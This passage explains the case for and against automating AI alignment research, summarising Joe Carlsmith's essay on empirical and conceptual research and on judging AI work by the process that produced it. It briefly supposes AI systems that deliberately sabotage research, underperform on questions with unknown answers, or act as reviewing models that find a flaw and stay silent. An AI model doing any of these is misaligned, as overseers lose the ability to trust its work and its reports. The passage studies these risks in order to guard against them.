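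If nobody can evaluate alignment research, human researchers cannot show which of their own proposals deserve trust either. Better evaluation would therefore be useful whoever does the research. Research by AI is still less safe than research by humans, because an AI system could produce far more proposals and might have been trained to make them persuasive.

#### Which alignment research is easier to evaluate

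The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two kinds of alignment research in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Empirical research produces predictions that experiments can test, such as the prediction that a training method will make a model more honest. Conceptual research consists of arguments that neither experiments nor formal proofs can currently settle, such as an account of how a future system might become dangerous or the overall case that a new system is safe to use.

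Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the empirical part. Researchers can repeat experiments on AI models quickly and can inspect or change any part of a model, which biologists cannot do with a brain. Conceptual work is more worrying because people have to judge it mainly by thinking and arguing, and philosophy and politics suggest that this often fails to produce agreement. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using the results to help automate conceptual research safely.

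People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of work. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. For research by AI, this would mean studying how the system was trained and how well it does on questions with known answers. That evidence is useful only if the system works equally hard on questions whose answers nobody knows.

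Carlsmith distinguishes deliberate sabotage by an AI system from honest errors that are hard to evaluate. Leike's method, in which one model points out another's mistakes, is much weaker against sabotage if both models share the aim behind it, because the reviewing model could find a flaw and not report it.
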